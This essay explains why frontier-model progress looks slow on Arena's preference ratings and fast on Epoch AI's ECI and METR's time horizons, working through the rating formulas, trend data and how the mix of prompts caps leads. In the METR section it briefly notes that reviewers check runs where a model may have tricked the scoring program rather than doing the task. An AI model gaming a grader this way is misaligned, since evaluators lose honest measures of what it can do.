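# Why benchmark progress and human-preference ratings diverge in frontier language models

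## How the arena, the capability index and the time-horizon chart get their numbers

Frontier language models are the most capable text-generating AI systems available at a given time, such as recent versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers, companies and governments follow their progress through a few public measures. Some use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Others use votes from people who read two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better.

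Benchmark results and human-preference ratings have diverged since mid-2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from dozens of benchmarks, has risen steeply since 2024. So has the 50% time horizon measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. The top rating has climbed more slowly on Arena, a public site (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The three measures cover many of the same models, so the difference must come from the raw results or from how they are converted into a number.

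All three numbers come from the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference between two quantities into a probability. The difference is between two models on Arena, between a model and a benchmark in ECI, and between a model and the length of a task in METR's chart.

### Arena: from a vote to a rating

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, on any subject. Two unnamed models answer each prompt, and their answers appear side by side. The visitor votes for the better one, or marks them as tied or both bad, and can keep chatting before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each such comparison is called a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of scores out of ten because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric. By January 2024 the site had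 about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so a typical battle was a single prompt with two replies.

Under Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model. Unreleased models can take part under code names, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes through an experiment that turns a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles include the earlier conversation and tend to have longer and harder prompts.

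Arena discards some votes before it computes anything. It thins out the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model give away its name, which are under 4%. It also removes users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$ of two models to the chance that a voter prefers model $i$:

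$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

When two models have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each has a one-half chance of winning. A 25-point lead raises the leader's chance to $1/(1+10^{-0.0625})$, or about 54%. A 100-point lead raises it to about 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Models separated by small gaps at the top of the leaderboard are therefore almost evenly matched, and a model that trails by 25 points still wins about 46 of every 100 battles.

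The formula also lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a battle. Each extra point of lead multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so leads add up. If model A leads B by 25 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 125, and the formula gives A a 67% chance of beating C.

Arena calculates ratings from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. If there were only two models and one won 640 of 1,000 battles, the winner would be rated 100 points higher. With hundreds of models, no set of ratings reproduces every pair's win rate exactly, so Arena uses the ratings that fit the results best overall. It gives less weight to each battle between models that meet often, so that a popular pairing does not dominate the result.

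The formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves each predicted win rate unchanged, so the votes cannot be used to determine whether the best model should be at 1,100 or 1,600. One point on the scale has to be fixed by convention, and Chiang and colleagues do this by setting one model's coefficient to zero. Fits with different anchors can produce very different ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the site's ranking code, includes a sample fit with a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,098. A copy of the public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has an experimental version from the same month at 1,440. The two fits use different votes, but nearly all of the 342-point gap must come from the choice of anchor, because a real gap of that size would mean that one version of Gemini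 2.5 Pro beats the other in 88% of battles.

Arena estimates all ratings together, so an old model's rating can move even if the model has not changed. Votes comparing a new model with older ones add evidence about those older models, and indirectly about every other model. If the anchor model does better in this month's votes than in last year's, every other rating falls relative to it. Changes in method can also move ratings. When Arena began counting votes from interrupted chats, it also started adding the ones it had collected since March 2026, and it warned that existing scores could shift slightly.

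Many people still call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system, and the site did begin with Elo. In chess, officials update a rating after each game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(S - P)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the chance of winning that the old ratings implied, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits human players because they improve and decline. LMSYS, the group that launched the site, dropped this method in late 2023 and explained why in its blog post *Chatbot Arena*. The ratings varied so much that LMSYS had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders to get stable scores. Released models mostly stay fixed, and LMSYS had the full history of battles, so it didn't need to update the ratings after each game. The Bradley-Terry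 fit that replaced the old method ignores the order of battles, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and keeps the 400-point convention.

The same post describes an early check on whether the pool of opponents had affected a model's rating. LMSYS had rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,201 and the June version at 1,152. One possible explanation was that the March version had left the site before many newer models arrived, so it had never faced them. LMSYS brought it back, collected 1,000 new votes, and found that it still did well.

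Each rating comes with a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025 Arena computed these intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting; it now uses a direct formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. In the sample fit from *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124 with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, while the interval for the March preview is more than twice as wide. Arena uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks, called a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Grok 4, third by score among the ten models in the sample, has a rank spread of second to eighth. The intervals cover only random variation in which votes came in, not changes in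 who visits the site or what they ask.

Arena can add terms to the formula to correct for known biases. It found that voters in the interrupted chats favoured the answer on the left, so it now estimates and removes that advantage. Style control adjusts for the length and formatting of answers in the same way. Arena also runs separate leaderboards for web development, images, search and other uses. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it has also offered rankings that use reward models trained on past preferences instead of human voters. "Arena ratings" here means ratings from Text Arena, the text-chat leaderboard, which uses human votes.

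### ECI: many exams, one scale

Benchmarks quickly become too easy to distinguish new models. GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, separated the models of 2023 well, but the first GPT-4 had already scored 92% on it, according to data from Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, most models before 2025 scored close to zero. Neither test alone can show progress from 2023 to today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ECI, which combines many tests of different difficulty into a single scale that covers a wide range of ability.

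The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model $m$ should get on a benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI value. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast scores rise as capability passes that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Models far above a benchmark's difficulty all score near 100%, and models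 far below it all score near zero, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes models within either group.

Epoch AI doesn't know any of these quantities in advance, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has. This requires overlap between the tests that different models have taken, as three models from Epoch AI's published data illustrate. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K but only 7% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4o mini links them. Its two scores show how much harder the mock AIME is than GSM8K, and GPT-5's score on the mock AIME then places it well above GPT-4o mini. In Epoch AI's fit,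 which used many more scores than these five, Mistral 7B came out at 112, GPT-4o mini at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues worked with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Item response theory normally uses results on individual questions, but these are often unavailable, so they used each model's average on a whole benchmark. Their fit did not use release dates or computing power, so the rise in capability over time was not built into it. Epoch AI has since moved from least squares to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every model. Coverage is now 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. To be included in the fit, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are informative.

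ECI needs two anchors, while Arena needs only one. On Arena, the constant 400 already fixes the size of a point, so only the starting point has to be chosen. As on Arena, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty in ECI leaves the expected scores unchanged. Because ECI's slopes are also free, multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten leaves them unchanged too. Epoch AI fixes both the starting point and the size of a point by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. As Epoch AI explains in its answers to common questions, a value means nothing by itself, the scale has no maximum, and new data can shift the values of old models, just as new votes do on Arena.

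A point also means something different on the two scales. A 25-point lead on Arena means a 54% win rate anywhere on the scale, but the effect of a 10-point lead on ECI depends on the benchmark. From 140 to 150 ECI points, the expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI.

Before computing ECI, Epoch AI puts every benchmark on a scale from zero to one, with random guessing at zero, and raises scores to compensate for questions it knows are faulty. This correction can be large, since the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers. When a model has several settings, such as more or less time to reason, ECI uses the best result on each benchmark, so it reflects the upper end of what the model can do. Arena often lists such settings as separate entries, each with its own rating based on the configuration visitors used.

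ECI does not include votes from Arena. Epoch AI left out Elo-style leaderboards because their ratings do not fit a scale from zero to one. Some of ECI's 59 benchmarks do rely on human judgement, however. One is GDPval, which has 1,320 workplace tasks from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, experts in the field compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a human professional, both unlabelled, and rank the two. This is similar to an arena battle, except that the judge is a specialist and the model's opponent is a person. Another benchmark, LMCA, measures how well models rate informal arguments in philosophy and related subjects, and Epoch AI notes that domain experts supplied the ratings for comparison. Most of ECI comes from tasks with a definite right answer, and the human judges in the rest are experts who work through set tasks.

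ECI's 59 inputs include METR's time horizons. A single input cannot account for much of ECI's rise, but because of this overlap, agreement between the two measures is not wholly independent evidence.

### METR: difficulty in human working time

ECI estimates a test's difficulty from which models pass it. METR instead measures difficulty by timing people. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from short exercises to projects that take a specialist many hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced the current version, which uses a larger set. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

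To time most tasks, METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long (the ordinary average would be two and a half). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The professionals start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, so METR thinks its figures probably exceed the time someone already familiar with the work would need.

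Then the AI attempts the same tasks. METR equips the model with tools and software that let it act in many steps, and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the text it may produce. Reviewers look at runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the result where necessary. For each model METR now has a list of task lengths and successes, and it fits a logistic curve to them. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from four to eight. One way to write it is

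$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A hypothetical model succeeds in 92% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 69% at one-hour tasks, 31% at four-hour tasks and 8% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with $\beta = 0.8$ passes through all four points and crosses 50% at two hours, midway between one hour and four on a logarithmic scale. This is the model's 50% time horizon, even though the set contains no two-hour task. The same curve gives a success rate of 80% at about 36 minutes, which METR would report as the 80% time horizon. A better model that succeeded in 69% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 31% at eight-hour tasks would have a 50% time horizon of four hours.

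Real models show the same decline in success as tasks get harder. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the models of the day almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. The 50% figure is an average over tasks, and a model's results on a single task can be much more consistent. GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

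A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. METR has had to correct the second reading, which the measure's name encourages. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but any given set of tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length. Once a model completes nearly every task, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Small choices in fitting the curve matter more near that limit. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the procedure lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Unlike the other two scales, this one needs no anchor model, because its unit comes from human working time.

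| | Arena rating (Text Arena) | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Votes between two answers to visitors' own prompts | Scores on 59 benchmarks | Successes and failures on over a hundred technical tasks, with human completion times |
| Judge | Visitors to the site | Mostly answer keys and automatic tests; experts on a few benchmarks | Automatic checks; people review suspicious runs |
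| Unit | Points; a lead of 100 means about 64% wins | Points; 20 separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 | Minutes or hours of skilled human work |
| Ceiling | None in the formula | None in the formula, though single benchmarks stop at 100% | None in the unit; unreliable above 16 hours with the current tasks |

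## What the published trends show

### The top rating on Text Arena

The highest rating on Text Arena had reached 1,300 by August 2024 and 1,450 by June 2025, a gain of 150 points in ten months. Over the next 17 months it rose another 77 points, to 1,527 on 22 November 2026, when Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among 427 models.

| Top rating | Reached by | Pace since the row above (points per year) |
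|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | August 2024 | |
| 1,350 | December 2024 | 150 |
| 1,400 | March 2025 | 200 |
| 1,450 | June 2025 | 200 |
| 1,500 | February 2026 | 75 |
| 1,527 | 22 November 2026 | 35 |

The dates are accurate only to the month, so the pace in a three-month row could be off by a third or more. Estimates over longer periods are more reliable, at about 180 points a year up to June 2025 and about 54 a year since. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a new leader has a 74% chance of beating the leader of a year earlier at the first pace and a 58% chance at the second.

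The slowdown also appears when the series is divided at two dates other than June 2025. Dividing it at March 2025 gives about 170 points a year before and 75 after, and dividing it at February 2026 gives about 133 before and 35 after.

The end date matters more, because the recent gains came all at once. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena with a score of 1,506, one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The top score had barely changed in seven months. Google's Gemini 4 models then raised it by about 20 points within a few weeks. A trend line drawn in September would have shown a gain of about 45 points a year since June 2025.

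Arena has also published its leaderboard history as a dataset. In the announcement, Arena reported that the average rating of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 just under three years later. That is roughly 170 points a year, close to the pace just before June 2025.

### ECI and time horizons

ECI did not slow down in the same way. Epoch AI describes the index's frontier trend with two straight lines, each fitted to models that set a record on release. One rises by about 6 points a year and covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The other rises by about 14 points a year and covers 13 reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

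The trend line for reasoning models also starts higher. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the older line was at 132.6. If the older trend had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about 18.5 points above that projection, which is almost as large as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Newer scores have stayed close to the line. Extended past its last data point, the line reaches 165 to 166 in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of that month, and Lee gives it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

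Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so a steeper second line is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, which was how well a curve predicts data it has not seen. The study covered four metrics:

- ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from results on WeirdML V2

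Epoch AI tried eight curves for each metric, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to only the early data (up to June 2024 for ECI) and measured how far the predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and measured again. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off.

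On three of the four metrics, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single line did best, perhaps because that test puts tight limits on models. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

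Epoch AI reached the same conclusions when it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it interpolated between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The exact growth rate is less certain, since several upward-bending curves predicted each metric nearly as well as the two lines. The study also does not isolate the cause of the acceleration, because companies began using more computing power at answer time and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the same few months. The three accelerating metrics also focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

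METR's estimates of the pace have risen too. With its current task set, METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023. The estimate from the older task set was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 that includes the new estimate. Over the whole record since 2019, both task sets give a doubling time of about 196 days. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 a year, and doubling every 131 days multiplies it by 6.9.

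Time horizons at the frontier have grown quickly since August 2025, when GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, lists GPT-5.2 at 5.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12, down from METR's estimate of about 14.5 before the March 2026 correction. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists at 16 hours or more, the limit of that task set.

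On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be about 17 times GPT-5's time horizon, 13 months later, although METR changed its tasks in between. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year.

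In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could change the doubling time as well.

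Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also not add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens comparisons with the period when the best models' time horizons were between two and 30 minutes, but it does not explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

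### The same models on both scales

Growth in ECI scores sped up about nine months before the top arena rating slowed, and for most of a year both measures climbed quickly. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the best ECI score rose from 130.0 to 147.5 and the top arena rating rose by 150 points, or nearly nine rating points for each point of ECI. By October 2026, the best ECI score was at least 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The top arena rating had gained only another 77 points by November, or about four for each point of ECI.

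The split is sharper in individual models. The ratings below are from 22 November 2026, except those for the two OpenAI models, which are from 22 October.

| Model | Arena rating | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,485 | 161.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,480 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 four months after Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on ECI, and the 90% intervals of their scores do not overlap. That gap is about the same as the one between o1, released in December 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. On Arena, Fable 5 leads by one point, so voters are almost equally likely to choose either model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names the later Claude Fable 5.2 as one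 of the top two models on ECI, but its Arena rating is 1,502, one point below that of Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's models have the widest gap between their positions on the ECI and on Text Arena, the leaderboard that Chiang and colleagues founded. On 22 October GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 27th on Text Arena, about five points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although their confidence intervals overlap. In Epoch AI's September data, which predates GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol was within 1.5 points of the ECI record. GPT-6 Astra had been on Text Arena since 11 September and shared the ECI lead in October, but no OpenAI model was in Text Arena's top 15 on 22 November.

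The two measures sometimes agree. Gemini 4 Carbon is also too new to be in Epoch AI's September data, but Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family, is second on Arena and close to the top of ECI. Google's newest models therefore do well on both measures, while OpenAI's do well mainly on benchmarks.

Arena ratings and benchmark scores once ranked models more similarly than they do now. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared arena ratings with a single factor extracted from several benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. One accounted for 74% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.86. Among twelve recent models with arena ratings above 1,480 and an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score in Epoch AI's September data, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.1. Much of that drop is expected because these models are all close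 together at the top, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, a leading model's position on one measure is now a poor predictor of its position on the other.

### How much of the slowdown comes from Arena's scale

The published milestone ratings come from different fits, and the scale has shifted between them. In late 2023, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,201. In November 2026, it ranked 307th on Text Arena, between IBM's Granite 4.1 8B at 1,305 and a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Arena had rated 1,280 in September. OpenAI had not changed the model, but its rating was 80 to 100 points higher.

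GPT-4o has moved in the same direction. When OpenAI released it in May 2024, no model had reached a rating of 1,300. It now ranks 236th, between Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (198th) and Google's Gemma 3 12B (244th), which had ratings of 1,382 and 1,342 in September. Interpolating between those ratings by rank puts GPT-4o near 1,350.

Style control, changes in the anchor, and changes in the mix of opponents may each account for part of this shift. In March 2025, Arena's headline score did not include style control, and the leaderboard showed the style-controlled ranking in a separate column. Arena now applies style control by default.

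Comparing old and new models on the current leaderboard avoids the problem, because all the ratings come from one fit with the same corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in June 2025, ranked 95th in November 2026. Interpolating by rank gives it a rating of about 1,440, and it was rated 1,455 in autumn 2025, so its current rating is probably between the two. The estimates in this table are based on those figures.

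| From | To | Rating gain per year, single fit | ECI gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 50 | about 2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 85–100 | about 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50–60 | about 15 |

Measured on a single scale, the pace of improvement fell by roughly 40% after mid-2025, not by the 70% that the milestones suggest. It fell from the pace of an unusually fast year to about that of 2023–24. A new leader's chance of beating one from a year earlier fell from about 63% to 58%, whereas the milestones imply a drop from 74%. Most of the upward shift in the scale must have come before mid-2025, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated rating is still close to the 1,450 that the leader reached in June of that year.

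ECI rose at almost the same rate in the two later periods, while gains in the arena rating shrank. ECI is now rising several times as fast as in 2023–24, and the arena rating is rising at about the same pace as it did then. The ECI figure for that first period is rough, though, because GPT-4's score has a wide interval, from 121 to 130.

Two newer models allow a check that doesn't depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating. Gemini 3 Pro set the ECI record in November 2025. A year later it ranked 24th on Text Arena, where models near that rank are rated around 1,485. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore leads it by about 40 points, which gives Carbon a 56% chance of winning a battle. After almost nine months, Carbon leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 24 points, which gives it a 53% chance of winning.

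Small numbers of votes cannot explain the slowdown either. Carbon entered the leaderboard in late October with 4,403 votes and a 95% interval from 1,518 to 1,537. Across that interval, the published pace since June 2025 ranges from 48 to 61 points a year. Carbon's rating also held steady as votes came in. It was 1,526 on 18 November, according to Arena (2026), and 1,527 four days later. New leaders had few votes in earlier years too. The March 2025 leader had about 5,100 votes and an interval of eight points either way. If anything, picking the highest of many uncertain ratings tends to overstate the top one. Since September 2025, Arena has marked ratings from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

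Arena's changes of method are a bigger complication, because many of them came just after the apparent break. The site tightened its filters on 14 July 2025 and introduced new weights for battles on 23 July. It began removing users with anomalous voting patterns in September, reworked its data pipeline in January 2026 and added votes from interrupted chats in May. Arena said the January rework changed the rankings only minimally, though models with few votes could move more. A single change of this kind can raise or lower the series once, but it would not produce small gains month after month, and it cannot explain the small leads of new models within the November 2026 fit. A lasting change in who votes or what they ask could explain both, because it would alter the win rates themselves.

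Delays in listing new models on Text Arena are too short to matter. Claude Fable 5 joined the day after its release, GPT-5.5 after four days, and GPT-5.6 Sol after 22 days.

### A forecast that ratings first beat and then missed

In early 2025 researchers had good reason to treat arena ratings as a measure of general capability. Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do on programming and cybersecurity benchmarks by first predicting the best arena rating from the release date, then predicting the benchmark score from that rating. In tests on past data, the rating predicted benchmark scores with a typical error of 0.080 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.068 for a factor extracted from other benchmarks, which was only slightly better.

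The first step was a straight line through the ratings of record-setting models, and it fitted them closely. The line rises by about 159 points a year. By the middle of 2025, new models were well above it:

| Model | Rating on the line | Actual rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 1,375 | 1,418 | +43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,384 | 1,455 | +71 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 1,406 | 1,442 | +36 |

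At that point, arena ratings were rising faster than expected. The shift in Arena's scale is a simpler explanation for at least part of the excess than the suggestion that models had become better at persuading voters. GPT-4o's rating has risen by around 50 points since its release, although the model has not changed. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their line to ratings from before the shift. They had warned that a rating has meaning only within the pool in which Arena calculated it, and that ratings as a whole might shift before the forecast date.

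The excess later became a shortfall. The line reaches 1,500 in March 2026, about a month after Arena's leader did. For 22 November 2026 it gives about 1,612, 85 points above Gemini 4 Carbon's rating. Raising the line by 50 points to allow for the shift in scale would increase the shortfall to about 135.

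## Why the same progress can look fast on one scale and slow on another

A model gains points on Arena only when voters prefer its answers to those of other models. The size of its lead therefore depends on what voters ask as well as on how much the model has improved.

### How the mix of prompts limits a lead

Suppose a new model gives visibly better answers than its opponent on a share $h$ of the prompts, and wins 90% of the battles on those prompts. On all the others, both models already do well and the votes split evenly. The new model's overall win rate is

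$$P = 0.9h + 0.5(1-h) = 0.5 + 0.4h$$

and its lead in rating points, from the Bradley-Terry formula, is $400\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$.

With $h$ at 20%, the new model wins 58% of battles and leads by about 56 points. With $h$ at 10%, it wins 54% and leads by about 28. In both cases it wins 90% of battles on hard prompts, which alone would give it a 382-point lead, but the even votes on easy prompts dilute that advantage.

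The mix of prompts also limits how large the lead can get. If the new model answered the hard 20% perfectly and won every one of those battles, it would still win only 60% overall, a lead of about 70 points. While the mix stays the same, no later model can do better than this against any earlier model that already handles the easy prompts.

| Share of prompts with a visible difference | Lead when the new model wins 90% of them | Lead when it wins all of them |
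|---|---|---|
| 50% | 147 points | 191 points |
| 20% | 56 points | 70 points |
| 10% | 28 points | 35 points |
| 5% | 14 points | 17 points |

By this calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would mean that voters see a clear difference on about 9% of prompts. But we can't establish that from the rating alone. If a share $h$ of battles are hard and the new model wins a share $w$ of them, its overall win rate is $0.5 + h(w - 0.5)$, so a small lead could come from a small $h$ or a small $w$. Winning 90% of battles on a tenth of prompts and winning 70% on a fifth of them both give an overall win rate of 54%.

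Some evidence suggests that easy prompts produce even results. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of prompts from 3,000 Arena battles. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The effect was modest, and it mostly disappeared at other levels of difficulty. Votes can also split evenly without draws if people choose at random between two good answers.

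A better model probably gets a chance to show its advantage less often than before. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk on Arena's data, reports how often voters marked both answers as bad in battles between the top 25 models. The rate fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI's o1 and about 9% by the time of the talk. This rate does not measure $h$, because a model can also win by improving on an acceptable answer, and visitors now ask harder questions. Gostev also argues that models cannot exhaust Arena as they can a benchmark, because one model will always be better than another. This is true of their order, but the gaps between them can still shrink towards zero.

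### Why the gaps stop adding up

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that leads add up. When only some prompts separate the models, they don't.

Suppose $h$ is fixed at 20% across three generations of models, A, B and C, and each model wins 90% of the hard battles against its predecessor (B against A, and C against B). Each then leads its predecessor by 56 points, so the formula puts C 112 points above A, with a 66% chance of winning. But C cannot win more than 60% of its battles with A. Even if C wins 81 of every 82 hard battles against A, the rate given by multiplying the odds, its lead is 69 points.

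No set of three ratings can reproduce these results. If every pair counts equally, the best fit puts 42 points between neighbours and 83 between A and C. The fit gets worse as more generations are added. With ten generations, the gap between neighbours shrinks to about 14 points and the whole series spans about 125, although each model still beats its predecessor in 58% of battles. A leaderboard could therefore show smaller and smaller gains while models kept improving at the same pace on the hard prompts.

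Arena's ratings are too spread out for $h$ to be 20% for every pair of models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is rated about 230 points below the current leader, which corresponds to a 79% chance of losing to it. A loss rate that high requires a visible difference on at least 58% of prompts. The early models evidently had faults that voters could see on most prompts, so the ceiling matters mainly in battles between recent models.

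When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ratings are only the scores that best fit a particular mix of prompts and weighting of model pairs, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. A different mix of prompts would give the same models different ratings.

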